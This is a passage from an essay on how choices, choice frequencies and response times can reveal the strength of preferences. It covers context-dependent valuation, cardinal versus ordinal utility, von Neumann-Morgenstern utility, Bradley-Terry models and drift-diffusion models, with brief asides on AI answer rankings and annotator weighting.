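An old comparison can also affect how animals and people choose in a new one. In *Stimulus preference and the transitivity of preference* (1992), Belke trained pigeons on two pairs of coloured keys with variable-interval schedules. In the first pair, one key made food available every 20 seconds on average and the other every 40. In the second pair, the averages were 40 and 80 seconds. Belke then put the two 40-second keys side by side in short tests without food. The pigeons preferred the one that had been paired with the 80-second key by roughly four to one, although pigeons that had learned only how often each key made food available should have pecked the two about equally.

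The pigeons may have valued that 40-second key more because it had been the better of its pair. But they may only have kept their habits from training, when they had learned to leave the other 40-second key for a better one and to stay longer at this one because its alternative was worse. It is hard to tell from pecks in a short test whether they valued the key more or were just used to staying at it.

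In *Context-dependent utility overrides absolute memory as a determinant of choice* (Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2010), starlings learned about options with different delays to food in separate contexts. When the birds later chose between options from different contexts, their choices could depend more on how an option had compared with its original alternative than on the delay itself.

People make a similar mistake with points. In *Two sides of the same coin* (2021), Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri had people learn about pairs of symbols by trial and error. A win was worth 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others, and a loss was worth nothing. The better symbol in each pair won 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. When the researchers then offered the worse symbol from a 10-point pair alongside the better symbol from a 1-point pair, people tended to choose the one from the 1-point pair,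 even though it earned an average of 0.75 points and the other earned 2.5.

Range adaptation would explain this. Suppose that people don't store the points themselves but where each result falls between the worst and best results in its pair:

stored result = (points − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

A win then counts as 1 and a loss as 0 in every pair, whether the win was 10 points or 1.

| Symbol | Average points | Average stored result |
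|---|---|---|
| Better of a 10-point pair | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Worse of a 10-point pair | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Better of a 1-point pair | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Worse of a 1-point pair | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who used only the stored results would prefer the symbol worth 0.75 points to the one worth 2.5. They would also see no difference between the two better symbols, although one was worth ten times as much.

This way of learning is reasonable because the two symbols in a 1-point pair differ by only half a point on average, and rescaling makes that difference as easy to notice as the five-point difference in a 10-point pair. It causes problems only when people have to compare symbols from different pairs, which may be rare outside a laboratory.

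Later work disputes whether people rescale at all. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) proposes that people also reward themselves for reaching a goal, such as getting the best result available. This is hard to distinguish from rescaling in a pair where every result is a win or a loss, but the two accounts differ when a third option gives an intermediate number of points. Under range adaptation, people learn an intermediate value for it, but under the goal account they may value it little more than a failure. Under both accounts, past comparisons affect the values people learn, so later offering them a symbol alone would not necessarily recover its value in points.

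### Which valuation to trust

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments leave open whether either joint or separate evaluation is reliable, so they don't support treating separate evaluation as the true measure and comparison as the source of bias. Hsee thinks which mode is better depends on the purpose. Joint evaluation is better at detecting which option has more of what people want, but separate evaluation may better predict how people will feel about an option when they have it, since they will usually have it without the alternative beside it. He imagines a novelist who asks a critic to compare two versions of a book. Even a critic with the same tastes as the readers may choose the wrong version, because each reader will see only one. People who rank AI answers side by side may make the same mistake when the user will receive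 only one answer.

In a 1992 study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, people judged two ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. One gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people saw both settlements, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they rated the settlements separately, 71% rated the equal split higher. Hsee and colleagues suggest that $600 is hard to judge alone, while unequal treatment is easy to notice. Bazerman and others later proposed that people rating one settlement do what they want and favour equal treatment, while people comparing two do what they think they should and take the larger sum. Neither answer is clearly a mistake, because people can reasonably disagree about whether being treated worse than a neighbour should count.

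In a practical decision, a difference between options matters if it will still have an effect after the comparison. Hsee and Zhang describe a man who compared two pairs of loudspeakers in a shop and bought the ugly pair because it sounded slightly better. At home he had nothing to compare the sound with, but he saw the speakers every day, and he soon moved them to the basement. They advise people to imagine living with each option by itself before choosing. That would have helped him, but it could mislead someone buying a music dictionary, who might pick the one with the clean cover and later fail to find some words that the other contained.

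## What utility theory can recover from choices

Suppose Nora never contradicts herself and picks the same drink however the options are presented. Utility theorists usually start from an ideal chooser like her and ask what her choices would reveal. Her choices between drinks reveal only how she ranks them, but her choices between gambles on drinks can reveal more. Absolute strength here means how much more someone values one option than another, measured first on that person's own scale and then in a unit that two people share.

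### Choices between sure things

A utility function *u* represents someone's choices if *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B) exactly when the person would choose A over B. If *f* is any increasing function, meaning that larger inputs give larger outputs, then *f*(*u*) keeps the same order and represents the choices just as well. For example, if Nora ranks coffee above tea and tea above water, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit her ranking no better than 100, 99 and 2, although the gaps are equal in the first set and very unequal in the second.

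Many nineteenth-century economists thought they needed more than an order of preference. They explained demand partly by a law of diminishing marginal utility, which says that each extra apple adds less utility than the one before. That requires comparing the sizes of differences in utility. Early in the twentieth century the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that an order was enough, and the British economists John Hicks and Roy Allen completed the argument in the 1930s. What a shopper buys depends on the rate at which they would swap one good for another, and this rate is the same for every utility function that keeps the order.

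For example, suppose Nora's utility from *x* apples and *y* bananas is *xy*. Her utility rises at the rate *y* as she gets more apples and at the rate *x* as she gets more bananas, so she would give up bananas for apples at a rate of *y*/*x* bananas per apple. Squaring her utility changes the two rates to 2*xy*² and 2*x*²*y*, but their ratio is still *y*/*x*.

| Utility function | Utility added by each further apple | Bananas she would give up per apple |
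|---|---|---|
| *xy* | stays the same | *y*/*x* |
| (*xy*)² | rises | *y*/*x* |
| log *x* + log *y* | falls | *y*/*x* |

She would buy the same fruit at the same prices in all three cases. Her shopping therefore could not reveal the middle column, and an economist would not need that column to predict what she buys.

Demand theory needs only a ranking of options, but economists drew larger conclusions from this result. In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) separate three claims that usually go together: utility only represents preferences, preferences only rank options, and choices only reveal that ranking. One can accept the first and reject the other two. For example, a person may well prefer coffee to tea by more than they prefer tea to water, even if economists can model their demand without this information.

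Some economists also thought that judgments about welfare could be made without measuring how much more a person values one outcome than another. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) attributes this view to Paul Samuelson, who once praised a dead colleague's persuasiveness by writing, "The man could almost make you believe in such absurd things as cardinal utility." But a host with one cup of coffee left may need to know which guest wants it more, a question that the theory of consumer choice never had to answer.

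### Comparing one gap with another

In a passage published in 1909, Pareto suggested that a consumer may know whether one change satisfies them more than another, but he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. The Polish economist Oskar Lange took up the idea in 1934. Moscati's *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* (2013) traces the concept of cardinal utility to the debate over these comparisons, which was most intense from 1934 to 1938. Popular histories often assume that the concept is older.

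A ranking is enough to compare some gaps in value. If Nora ranks coffee above tea and tea above water, the gap between coffee and water must be larger than the gap between coffee and tea, because the first gap includes the second. But the ranking doesn't show whether the gap between coffee and tea is larger than the gap between tea and water, since neither includes the other.

Suppose Nora says that the gap between her first and second choices is larger than the gap between her second and third. That rules out scoring them 3, 2 and 1, which would make the gaps equal, but it allows both 4, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1. She has ranked the gaps, but to measure them she needs to find gaps that are equal. On a scale where water is 0 and good coffee is 1, a blend of coffee that is exactly as far below good coffee as it is above water is 0.5. She can use more drinks to divide each half again, and so on, until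 the scale is as fine as anyone wants. Lange's proof that comparisons of gaps yield such a scale was unsound, but the mathematician Franz Alt gave a sound one in 1936. Results of this kind need either a very rich set of options or an assumption that options exist at the right points.

Gerasimou proposes using comparisons of preference strength without assigning numbers to the outcomes. For example, a parent may prefer School A to School B by more than they prefer School C to School D, and an analyst can use that judgment directly.

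The main objection to Lange's approach was that choices don't reveal these comparisons. Allen wrote in 1935 that only introspection, or questions about other people's experience, could support Lange's assumption. The Mises Institute's *Utility Theory*, which defends the Austrian school of economics, makes the same objection and adds that psychological magnitudes have no objective unit. Robbins denied that anyone could compare two people's satisfactions, but he thought one person could compare the strengths of their own preferences, such as their preference for a Rembrandt over a Holbein and their preference for the Holbein over a Munnings.

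In 1955 the philosopher Patrick Suppes and his colleague Muriel Winet described choices that might meet the objection. Give a woman a toaster and a floor waxer, then let her trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she gives up the toaster, she apparently gains more from that trade. One could also ask how much she would pay or work for each trade. (Suppes later considered how consistently people choose, which is a separate source of evidence about gaps.)

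Baccelli and Mongin think the trading method succeeds because it records a real choice and the choice concerns the sizes of two gaps. They also discuss the case in which both trades would leave her worse off. An experimenter could force her to make one, or could start her with the worse appliances and offer the reverse trades, which would be improvements. Suppes apparently never tried the method, and in 1965 he and the psychologist Duncan Luce knew of no experiments of this type.

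The method needs another assumption, because the woman ends up owning two appliances. One trade leaves her with a waffle iron and a waxer, and the other with a toaster and a blender. Her choice therefore compares

*u*(waffle iron) + *u*(waxer) with *u*(toaster) + *u*(blender),

and this is equivalent to comparing the two gaps only if the value of each pair is the sum of its parts. If she likes toast with a smoothie, she may keep the toaster and take the blender even though, taken separately, the waffle iron would be the bigger improvement.

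### Choices between gambles

A gamble avoids this problem because the person receives only one of the prizes. The philosopher Frank Ramsey recognized in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than how a person ranks outcomes. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a simpler version of this idea using known probabilities.

Suppose Nora can have tea for certain or a gamble that gives her coffee with some probability and otherwise water. If coffee is almost certain, she takes the gamble, and if water is almost certain, she takes the tea. Somewhere in between she is indifferent. Set coffee at 1 and water at 0, and say that she is indifferent when the chance of coffee is 70%. Then

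*u*(tea) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

On this scale, the step from water to tea is more than twice the step from tea to coffee. The method also works for options outside the original range. If she is indifferent between coffee for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of hot chocolate and a 20% chance of water, hot chocolate must be worth 1/0.8, or 1.25.

Nora still makes only pairwise judgments, but the options now include probabilities, which provide the extra information. An experimenter could start at 50% and halve the remaining range after each answer. Seven answers would locate her point of indifference to within one percentage point.

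Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that numbers found in this way will predict all her choices between gambles if, and only if, her preferences meet certain conditions. *Preference*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, lists five:

- For any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C, and the same holds for indifference.
- If she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. No prize is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering.
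- If she likes A at least as much as B, she also likes a gamble that includes A at least as much as the same gamble with B in its place.
- She cares only about the final probability of each prize, not about how many stages the gamble has.

Nora's choices can be predicted from each gamble's expected utility, which is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by the prize's probability. According to the theorem, any other set of numbers that predicts her choices this way differs from the original only in its zero and unit. With coffee at 10 and water at 3, for example, tea must be 7.9. Squaring the original numbers is no longer harmless, since it would put tea at 0.49 and leave the 70% gamble at 0.7, although Nora is indifferent between them.

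The result is an interval scale, so it doesn't show whether any of the drinks is good. Finding that out takes a different kind of question. Baccelli and Mongin add that the scale depends on the method of calculation. An analyst could square the expected utility of each gamble, and if the utilities are positive, the squares would rank the gambles in the same order. Nora's choices therefore fix the size of the gaps only after the analyst has decided to represent those choices by plain averages.

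People often break the conditions. In an example by the French economist Maurice Allais, a person chooses between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, their first choice implies that 0.11*u*(£1 million) is greater than 0.10*u*(£5 million), while their second implies the opposite. No utilities fit both choices, so the gap measured for these people would depend on which gambles the experimenter used.

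The method also requires people to take the stated probabilities at face value. Suppes doubted that they do, and with Donald Davidson and Sidney Siegel he looked for an event that people would treat as a fifty-fifty chance. Participants seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails and whether a die came up odd or even, so the researchers used a die engraved with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ to try to measure the utility of small sums of money. Baccelli and Mongin report that the data were inconclusive about whether people maximise expected utility.

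### Strength of preference or attitude to risk

Even if Nora meets all five conditions, 0.7 may not measure how much she likes tea. She may have accepted tea in place of a good chance of coffee because she dislikes risk.

Let *v* be the strength of her liking, with water again at 0 and coffee at 1. Suppose that her choices between gambles follow the square root of *v*. Felix's choices follow *v* itself.

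| | Strength of liking for tea, *v* | Utility that predicts choices | Utility of tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.49 | √*v* | 0.7 |
| Felix | 0.7 | *v* | 0.7 |

Nora and Felix are both indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water, and they make the same choice between any two gambles on these drinks. But Nora's liking rises slightly more from tea to coffee (0.51) than from water to tea (0.49), while Felix's rises much less from tea to coffee (0.3) than from water to tea (0.7). The utilities inferred from their choices don't match the sizes of Nora's two gaps, or even which gap is larger.

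In 1954, Daniel Ellsberg distinguished von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility from the measurable utility of earlier economists. The earlier economists meant something like satisfaction, which a person could judge without considering a gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived their numbers from choices between gambles, in order to predict choices under risk. Both kinds of utility may have an interval scale, but that is no reason to expect them to agree.

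Luce and Howard Raiffa pressed the objection in 1957, using a piece of algebra that had misled many people. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of *w* or *z* to an even chance of *y* or *x*. Then

½*u*(*w*) + ½*u*(*z*) > ½*u*(*y*) + ½*u*(*x*),

which rearranges to

*u*(*w*) − *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*).

The algebra in the last line is sound, but it doesn't establish that the person prefers *w* to *x* by more than they prefer *y* to *z*, because none of the five conditions concerns how much anyone prefers one thing to another. This view became common. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing the new utility with the old riskless kind, and *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* describes the numbers as cardinal only in relation to the probabilities in lotteries.

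The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking* (1953) that utility rests on the same principle in both fields, and that the two kinds of utility appear to differ because of such things as the irrationality of gamblers. In later work he explained why people's willingness to take risks might reveal how much they care about the prizes. Someone who meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions neither enjoys nor dreads the gamble itself. If Felix meets them and buys a lottery ticket at poor odds, the most likely reason is that the prize would change his life and he would hardly miss the price of the ticket.

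That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a love of gambling distorts these utilities. But it doesn't address Nora's case. She satisfies every condition and has no feelings about gambling itself, yet she demands better odds than how much she likes the outcomes would alone justify. To exclude her, Harsanyi needs a further premise, for instance that a rational person treats equal differences in liking as equally worth a risk.

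Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, set out the necessary and sufficient conditions for the two measures to agree, apart from their zero and unit. One condition of this kind is that if the step from *x* to *w* feels equal to the step from *z* to *y*, the person should be indifferent between an even chance of *w* or *z* and an even chance of *y* or *x*. An experimenter could test this, but would first need to measure the steps without using gambles, perhaps by offering trades like those for the appliances. So the critics are right about what the theorem proves, though Harsanyi's premise may still be true of many people. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to use Nora's 0.7 as a measure of how much she gains from a cup of tea, but not to someone who only wants to predict whether she will take a gamble.

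### Money and time as units

A more familiar way to measure the gap between two options is to ask what someone would give up to have the one they prefer. If Nora would pay at most £2 to have coffee instead of tea, and at most £1 to have tea instead of water, the first gap seems twice as large as the second. Baccelli and Mongin point out that such methods assume that she ranks sums of money the same way whatever else she has, and that some sum always exactly balances the difference between two options. For the ratio to be right, each pound must also be worth about the same to her.

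That is reasonable for drinks but not for houses. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value of an extra coin is inversely proportional to how much money a person already has, which makes the value of money logarithmic. On that assumption, someone with *m* pounds who would gain *g* from an option will pay at most

*p* = *m*(1 − e^(−*g*)).

When *g* is small, *p* is close to *mg*, so the person would pay almost exactly twice as much for an option with twice the gain. When *g* is 1, they would pay 63% of everything they have. Doubling *g* to 2 raises this to 86%, an increase of little more than a third.

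The formula also shows what goes wrong when comparing people. Suppose it holds for both Nora and Felix, with gains measured on a common scale, and that Nora has £2,000 to spend each week and Felix has £200.

| | Money | Gain from the last cup of coffee | Highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | £2,000 | 0.01 | £19.90 |
| Felix, on an ordinary day | £200 | 0.01 | £1.99 |
| Felix, after a sleepless night | £200 | 0.05 | £9.75 |

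Nora wins an auction for the cup on either day, even when Felix would gain five times as much from it. Both bid in pounds, but a pound means less to her. The host could try to correct for this by giving more weight to Felix's pounds. But to choose the weight, the host has to know how much a pound is worth to each of them, which is the comparison the auction was supposed to provide. The values of a pound used in the table are assumptions that the bids could not confirm.

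Time is fairer in one respect, because everyone has 24 hours in a day. If Felix would queue for half an hour and Nora for five minutes, the difference can't be due to his having more hours. But half an hour is harder to spare for a parent with two jobs than for someone with a free afternoon, and wealthy people can pay others to do their chores. Queuing times are still useful evidence, particularly for comparing two people with similar schedules.

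### Comparing two people

Choices between gambles don't answer Robbins's objection to comparing two people's satisfactions, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves each person's unit of utility arbitrary. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, quote the economist Gareth Myles, who thinks that going beyond separate scales takes "an increasing degree of pure faith". *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) explains that a planner who uses rankings of each person's differences in utility, without measuring them, still has to compare those rankings between people somehow.

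One way to compare people's preferences is to set each person's best option at 1 and worst at 0, but the result depends on which options are listed. Suppose Nora and Felix both have coffee at 1, tea at 0.7 and water at 0, so each gains 0.3 from getting coffee instead of tea. Adding a holiday that both like best changes their scores. Felix would give up a certain coffee for as little as a 10% chance of the holiday, with water otherwise, while Nora would need at least a 50% chance. With the holiday at 1, Felix's gain from getting coffee instead of tea falls to 0.03 and Nora's to 0.15. She now appears to gain five times as much as he does, although neither feels differently about coffee. The method also treats someone who cares intensely about everything the same as someone who cares about very little. Developers who pool judgments from many annotators must also choose how to weight them.

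Another possible unit is the smallest difference a person can detect. Argenziano and Gilboa note that people's choices show such a threshold, because nobody can perceive very small differences. Suppose Nora can tell apart fifty grades of drink between water and good coffee, and Felix only ten. One could count each grade as an equal gain. This unit is based on behaviour, but a professional taster can detect many more differences than other people without necessarily enjoying coffee more.

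Harsanyi proposed a thought experiment instead. The host imagines having an equal chance of becoming Nora or Felix, complete with that person's tastes and circumstances, and decides what to do with the coffee before finding out which. When the host imagines being Nora, the host must rank gambles as Nora does. The host's utilities for Nora's outcomes can therefore differ from Nora's own only in their zero and unit, and the same is true for Felix. The host will maximise

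½(*a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*ₙ) + ½(*a*ₓ*u*ₓ + *b*ₓ),

where *u*ₙ and *u*ₓ are Nora's and Felix's utilities, *a*ₙ and *a*ₓ are positive numbers that convert them into a common unit, and *b*ₙ and *b*ₓ adjust their zeros.

The host can find the conversion rate by answering more pairwise questions, such as whether it would be better to be Nora with tea or Felix with coffee, and by considering gambles between such lives. Pairwise choices can therefore provide a shared unit. But the rate depends on the host's choices, and another host might use a different one. Nora's and Felix's own choices could not be used to tell which host was right. Harsanyi thought that well-informed hosts would largely agree, because people are fundamentally similar psychologically and their tastes differ for reasons that others can understand. That is plausible in this example, but it is an assumption about human nature that cannot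 be established from Nora's and Felix's choices.

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if Nora, Felix and society as a whole all meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and society is indifferent whenever both of them are, then society's preferences follow a weighted sum of their utilities. He saw this as support for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being. The economists Amartya Sen, in the 1970s, and John Weymark, in 1991, objected that the theorem doesn't show that these utilities are amounts of well-being.

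Suppose for the sake of argument that well-being has a common scale, and that both Nora's and Felix's choices between gambles follow its square root. The host has two plans for the day:

| | Nora's well-being | Felix's well-being | Total well-being | Total of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| Plan B | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 1.1 |

A utilitarian would choose plan A, which produces more well-being. Plan B has the higher total if we add, with equal weights, the utilities that predict choices between gambles. The theorem permits this sum, even though maximising it does not maximise well-being. Harsanyi could reply that well-being is whatever these utilities measure, and that the square roots were therefore the right numbers. But someone who thinks Nora can be cautious about risks to her own well-being will reject that definition, and Nora's choices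 between gambles cannot settle the disagreement.

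## Choice frequencies and response times as measures of strength

People often choose differently when they face the same pair of options again, unlike the ideal chooser of utility theory. Nora, for example, may choose coffee over tea on most mornings and tea on the others. Psychologists and economists have used this inconsistency as evidence of how strongly people prefer one option to another, because people seem to waver more between options they value about equally. They have also used the time people take to choose. Absolute strength here means the size of the gap in value between two options, in a unit that stays the same from one pair to the next.

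### How often people confuse two options

In *A Mental Unit of Measurement* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a unit for qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting or the beauty of a rug. He assumed that a person's impression of the same specimen varies around an average from one look to the next. When two specimens are compared, this variation rarely reverses their order if their averages are far apart, so the person nearly always picks the same one, but reversals are common if the averages are close. How often the person picks each specimen therefore shows how far apart the averages are relative to the variation.

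Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, set out the equation. Suppose that impressions of A and B vary independently and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, with averages *u*A and *u*B and standard deviations σA and σB. Then

P(A over B) = Φ[(*u*A − *u*B)/√(σA² + σB²)],

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the number in brackets.

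The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is simpler to calculate. It gives every pair the same amount of noise and replaces the normal distribution of differences with a logistic one, which has a similar shape but thicker tails:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*u*A − *u*B))).

Solving for the gap gives *u*A − *u*B = ln[P/(1 − P)], the logarithm of the odds. If Nora chooses coffee over tea 73% of the time, the odds are 73 to 27 and the gap is about 1. The gap is about 2 at 88% and about 2.9 at 95%.

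These gaps seem to turn an ordinal scale into an interval scale, a step Stevens distrusted. In a passage that Adams and Messick quote, he called the assumption of a normal distribution "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales." They reply that people can test the assumption, as Thurstone also insisted. An analyst can turn any single frequency into a gap, but the gaps for several pairs have to add up. If Nora chooses coffee over tea 73% of the time and tea over water 73% of the time, the two gaps of 1 add up to 2, so she should choose coffee over water 88% of the time. If she chooses coffee over water only 75% of the time, the model is wrong.

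The reply is correct, but the test is better at rejecting the whole model than at identifying the right noise distribution. If the noise is normal and equally large for every drink, the predicted frequency of choosing coffee over water is 89% instead of 88%, and telling the two apart would take thousands of choices.

### What the scores leave open

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted choices, and the zero point is arbitrary. Thurstone's *The Measurement of Value* describes a study in which high-school students compared pairs of offences before and after watching a film about a gambler's life. After the film, they judged gambling to be much more serious. But if the film had made every offence seem worse by the same amount, their comparisons would have stayed the same.

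One can hide the arbitrary zero by rewriting the model. Let *w* = exp(*u*), so that

P(A over B) = *w*A/(*w*A + *w*B).

The numbers *w* form a ratio scale, but an option with twice the *w* does not have to be twice as good. Adding 100 to every *u* multiplies every *w* by exp(100) and leaves their ratios unchanged. An option with a *w* of zero could still be pleasant, because zero would only mean that the person never chooses it over any of the others.

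The unit is the noise. Write *s* for the amount of noise, and the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*u*A − *u*B)/*s*)).

Suppose the gap between coffee and tea is 1 for Nora and 2 for Felix, but Felix is twice as erratic, so *s* is 1 for her and 2 for him. Both choose coffee 73% of the time. Felix cares twice as much about the difference, but no number of choices between the two drinks would reveal this. The same problem arises when one person answers differently worded questions. Thurstone describes a thesis by Eggan in which different groups compared the same pairs of nationalities. One group said which they would rather associate with, another which they would rather have as a fellow student, and another which they would rather have their sister marry. The proportions differed considerably between groups, but the order of the nationalities was essentially the same. Thurstone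 thought the wording probably had a large effect on the scatter of people's impressions. It could also have changed how much nationality mattered to them, and the proportions for a single pair are consistent with either explanation.

Noise can also differ between options. Thurstone expected ambiguous things to produce more scattered impressions than clear ones. Suppose Nora's impressions average 1 for her usual coffee, 0 for tea and 1.5 for an unfamiliar blend, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. By Thurstone's equation, she chooses the usual coffee over tea 92% of the time and the blend over tea only 77% of the time. An analyst who assumed equal noise would conclude from this that she prefers her usual coffee to the blend, yet on average she likes the blend more and would choose it over the coffee 60% of the time.

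Choice frequencies also measure small gaps much better than large ones. If Nora chooses coffee on 18 of 20 mornings, the estimated gap is 2.2. At 19 it is 2.9, and at 20 the formula gives no finite answer, because a larger gap always fits a perfect record better. A perfect record has at least about a 5% chance of occurring if her true rate is 86% or more, so the analyst can say that the gap is probably at least 1.8 but cannot give an upper limit.

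Large gaps also depend more on the assumed noise distribution. The table sets the gap for a 73% choice at 1 in both models:

| Share choosing the better option | Gap with logistic noise | Gap with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

### One person's choices and many people's votes

Thurstone's equation has one version for a single person who judges each pair many times and another for many people who each judge every pair once. Adams and Messick note that the two versions have the same form. But a choice frequency of 73% can mean very different things in the two cases.

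Suppose 73 of 100 guests choose coffee over tea. They may all have the same slight preference for coffee and waver from day to day, or 73 of them may always choose coffee while the other 27 always choose tea. The Bradley-Terry gap is about 1 in both cases. The 73 may also hardly care which drink they get, while the 27 detest coffee. If each of the 73 gains 1 from having coffee instead of tea and each of the 27 loses 5, serving coffee to everyone produces a net loss of 62, even though the vote alone clearly favors coffee.

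A vote between two outcomes measures agreement. It also measures strength of preference only if people with weak preferences disagree with each other more than people with strong ones, and if the differences between people follow a known distribution in a common unit. The first condition is often reasonable. For example, customers will probably split evenly between two cafés that serve nearly identical coffee. But an even split can also come from two groups with strong and opposite tastes, and people can vote unanimously for £10.01 over £10 even though the difference is trivial.

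### Debreu's conditions and the extra penny

For repeated choices by one person, the dependence on an assumed noise distribution can be avoided. In 1958 the economist Gerard Debreu, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, gave three conditions under which choice frequencies yield an interval scale by themselves:

- The person always chooses one of the two options, so the two frequencies add up to 1.
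- If Nora chooses coffee over tea at least as often as she chooses juice over water, she also chooses coffee over juice at least as often as she chooses tea over water.
- The set of options is rich enough to fill the spaces between frequencies. If she chooses one drink over water 60% of the time and another 80% of the time, there is some drink that she would choose over water 70% of the time.

The second condition should hold if choice frequencies follow gaps in utility. If coffee minus tea is at least as large as juice minus water, then, by rearranging the terms, coffee minus juice is at least as large as tea minus water. When all three conditions hold, there are utilities such that she chooses A over B more often than C over D exactly when *u*(A) − *u*(B) is greater than *u*(C) − *u*(D).

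This gives choices a way to show which of two gaps is larger, which Allen thought Lange's approach lacked. It requires no gambles and no assumption about the shape of the noise. But Debreu's result concerns numbers whose differences reproduce the order of the frequencies. Those differences may not measure how much more Nora values one drink than another, because she may choose consistently simply because the drinks are easy to tell apart.

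Suppose Felix chooses a weekend in Rome over a weekend in Paris 60% of the time. When he is offered the Paris weekend with or without an extra penny, he takes the penny every time. If choice frequency measured strength of preference, the penny would matter much more to him than the choice of city, even though a penny is worth almost nothing to him. The two Paris weekends are otherwise identical, so he has nothing to weigh against the penny. Rome and Paris differ in dozens of ways, and his choice may vary because he thinks of different ones each time.

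In this case, an analyst who checked Debreu's second condition would see that no scale fits Felix's choices. Felix chooses Paris with the penny over Paris alone more often than he chooses Rome over Paris, so the condition requires him to choose Paris with the penny over Rome at least half the time. But a penny won't change his mind about the cities, so he still chooses Rome about 60% of the time.

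Other cases would pass every check. Suppose Felix values each pound coin equally and has to pick the larger of two heaps at a glance. If he perceives quantities by their ratios, as Fechner's law roughly implies, he will pick 20 coins over 10 exactly as often as 200 over 100. With heaps of every size, his choices could meet all of Debreu's conditions, and the resulting scale would show the two gaps between heaps as equal, although one is worth £10 to him and the other £100. The scale would accurately describe how well he tells heaps apart. I think this case is harder for anyone who wants to infer value from consistency, because they could not detect the mistake from the frequencies alone.

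One response is to model the difficulty of the comparison separately. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, describe a model by He and Natenzon in which how consistently people choose depends on the utility gap divided by a "distance" between the options. The penny creates only a small utility gap, but the two Paris weekends are so alike that the distance between them is even smaller, so the choice is easy. The analyst then has to estimate the distances as well as the utilities.

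### Why close choices take longer

A single choice doesn't show how strong a preference is, but Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, point out that people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. Psychologists found the same pattern long ago when people judged which of two numbers was larger or which of two colours they liked better. Outside the laboratory, journal editors take longer over papers whose quality makes the decision close. Chabris and colleagues asked people to choose between money now and money later, and estimated how heavily each person discounted the future. Estimates from response times alone were nearly identical to estimates from the choices.

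People spend the most time on choices where they have the least to gain. The usual explanation is that they don't know in advance how the options compare and have to find out. In the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better and chooses once the evidence for one of them reaches a fixed threshold. This happens quickly when one option is much better, because most of the evidence favors it, and takes longer when the options are close, because the evidence favors first one and then the other.

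Let μ be the average rate at which evidence builds up for the better option, σ the noise in the evidence, and *B* the threshold. Then

P(better option) = 1/(1 + exp(−2μ*B*/σ²)),

mean time = (*B*/μ) tanh(μ*B*/σ²).

The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula with a gap of 2μ*B*/σ². That gap includes the threshold, so a person's caution affects it as well as their preferences. The table shows three cases, with σ at 1:

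| | Rate of evidence, μ | Threshold, *B* | Share choosing the better option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Stronger preference | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| More caution | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

Using the model with both choices and response times, one can tell that the cautious person's rate of evidence accumulation hasn't changed. Choices alone would make that person's preference look stronger, while response times alone would make it look weaker.

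### What response times can identify

The drift-diffusion model makes detailed assumptions about how people decide. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ask what one can learn with much weaker ones. They start by pointing out that, without any assumption about noise, choice frequencies don't even show which option a person values more on average. Suppose Nora likes coffee better than tea by 1 on six mornings out of ten, and likes tea better by 3 on the other four. She chooses coffee 60% of the time, but on average she likes tea better by 0.6.

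Response times can rule this out. Assume only that a larger gap at the moment of choice produces a faster choice, and that a gap of a given size produces the same speed whichever option it favours. Nora's strong cravings for tea would then show up as quick choices of tea. The test is to count the choices made within each possible time limit. In this invented example, Nora and Felix each choose 100 times:

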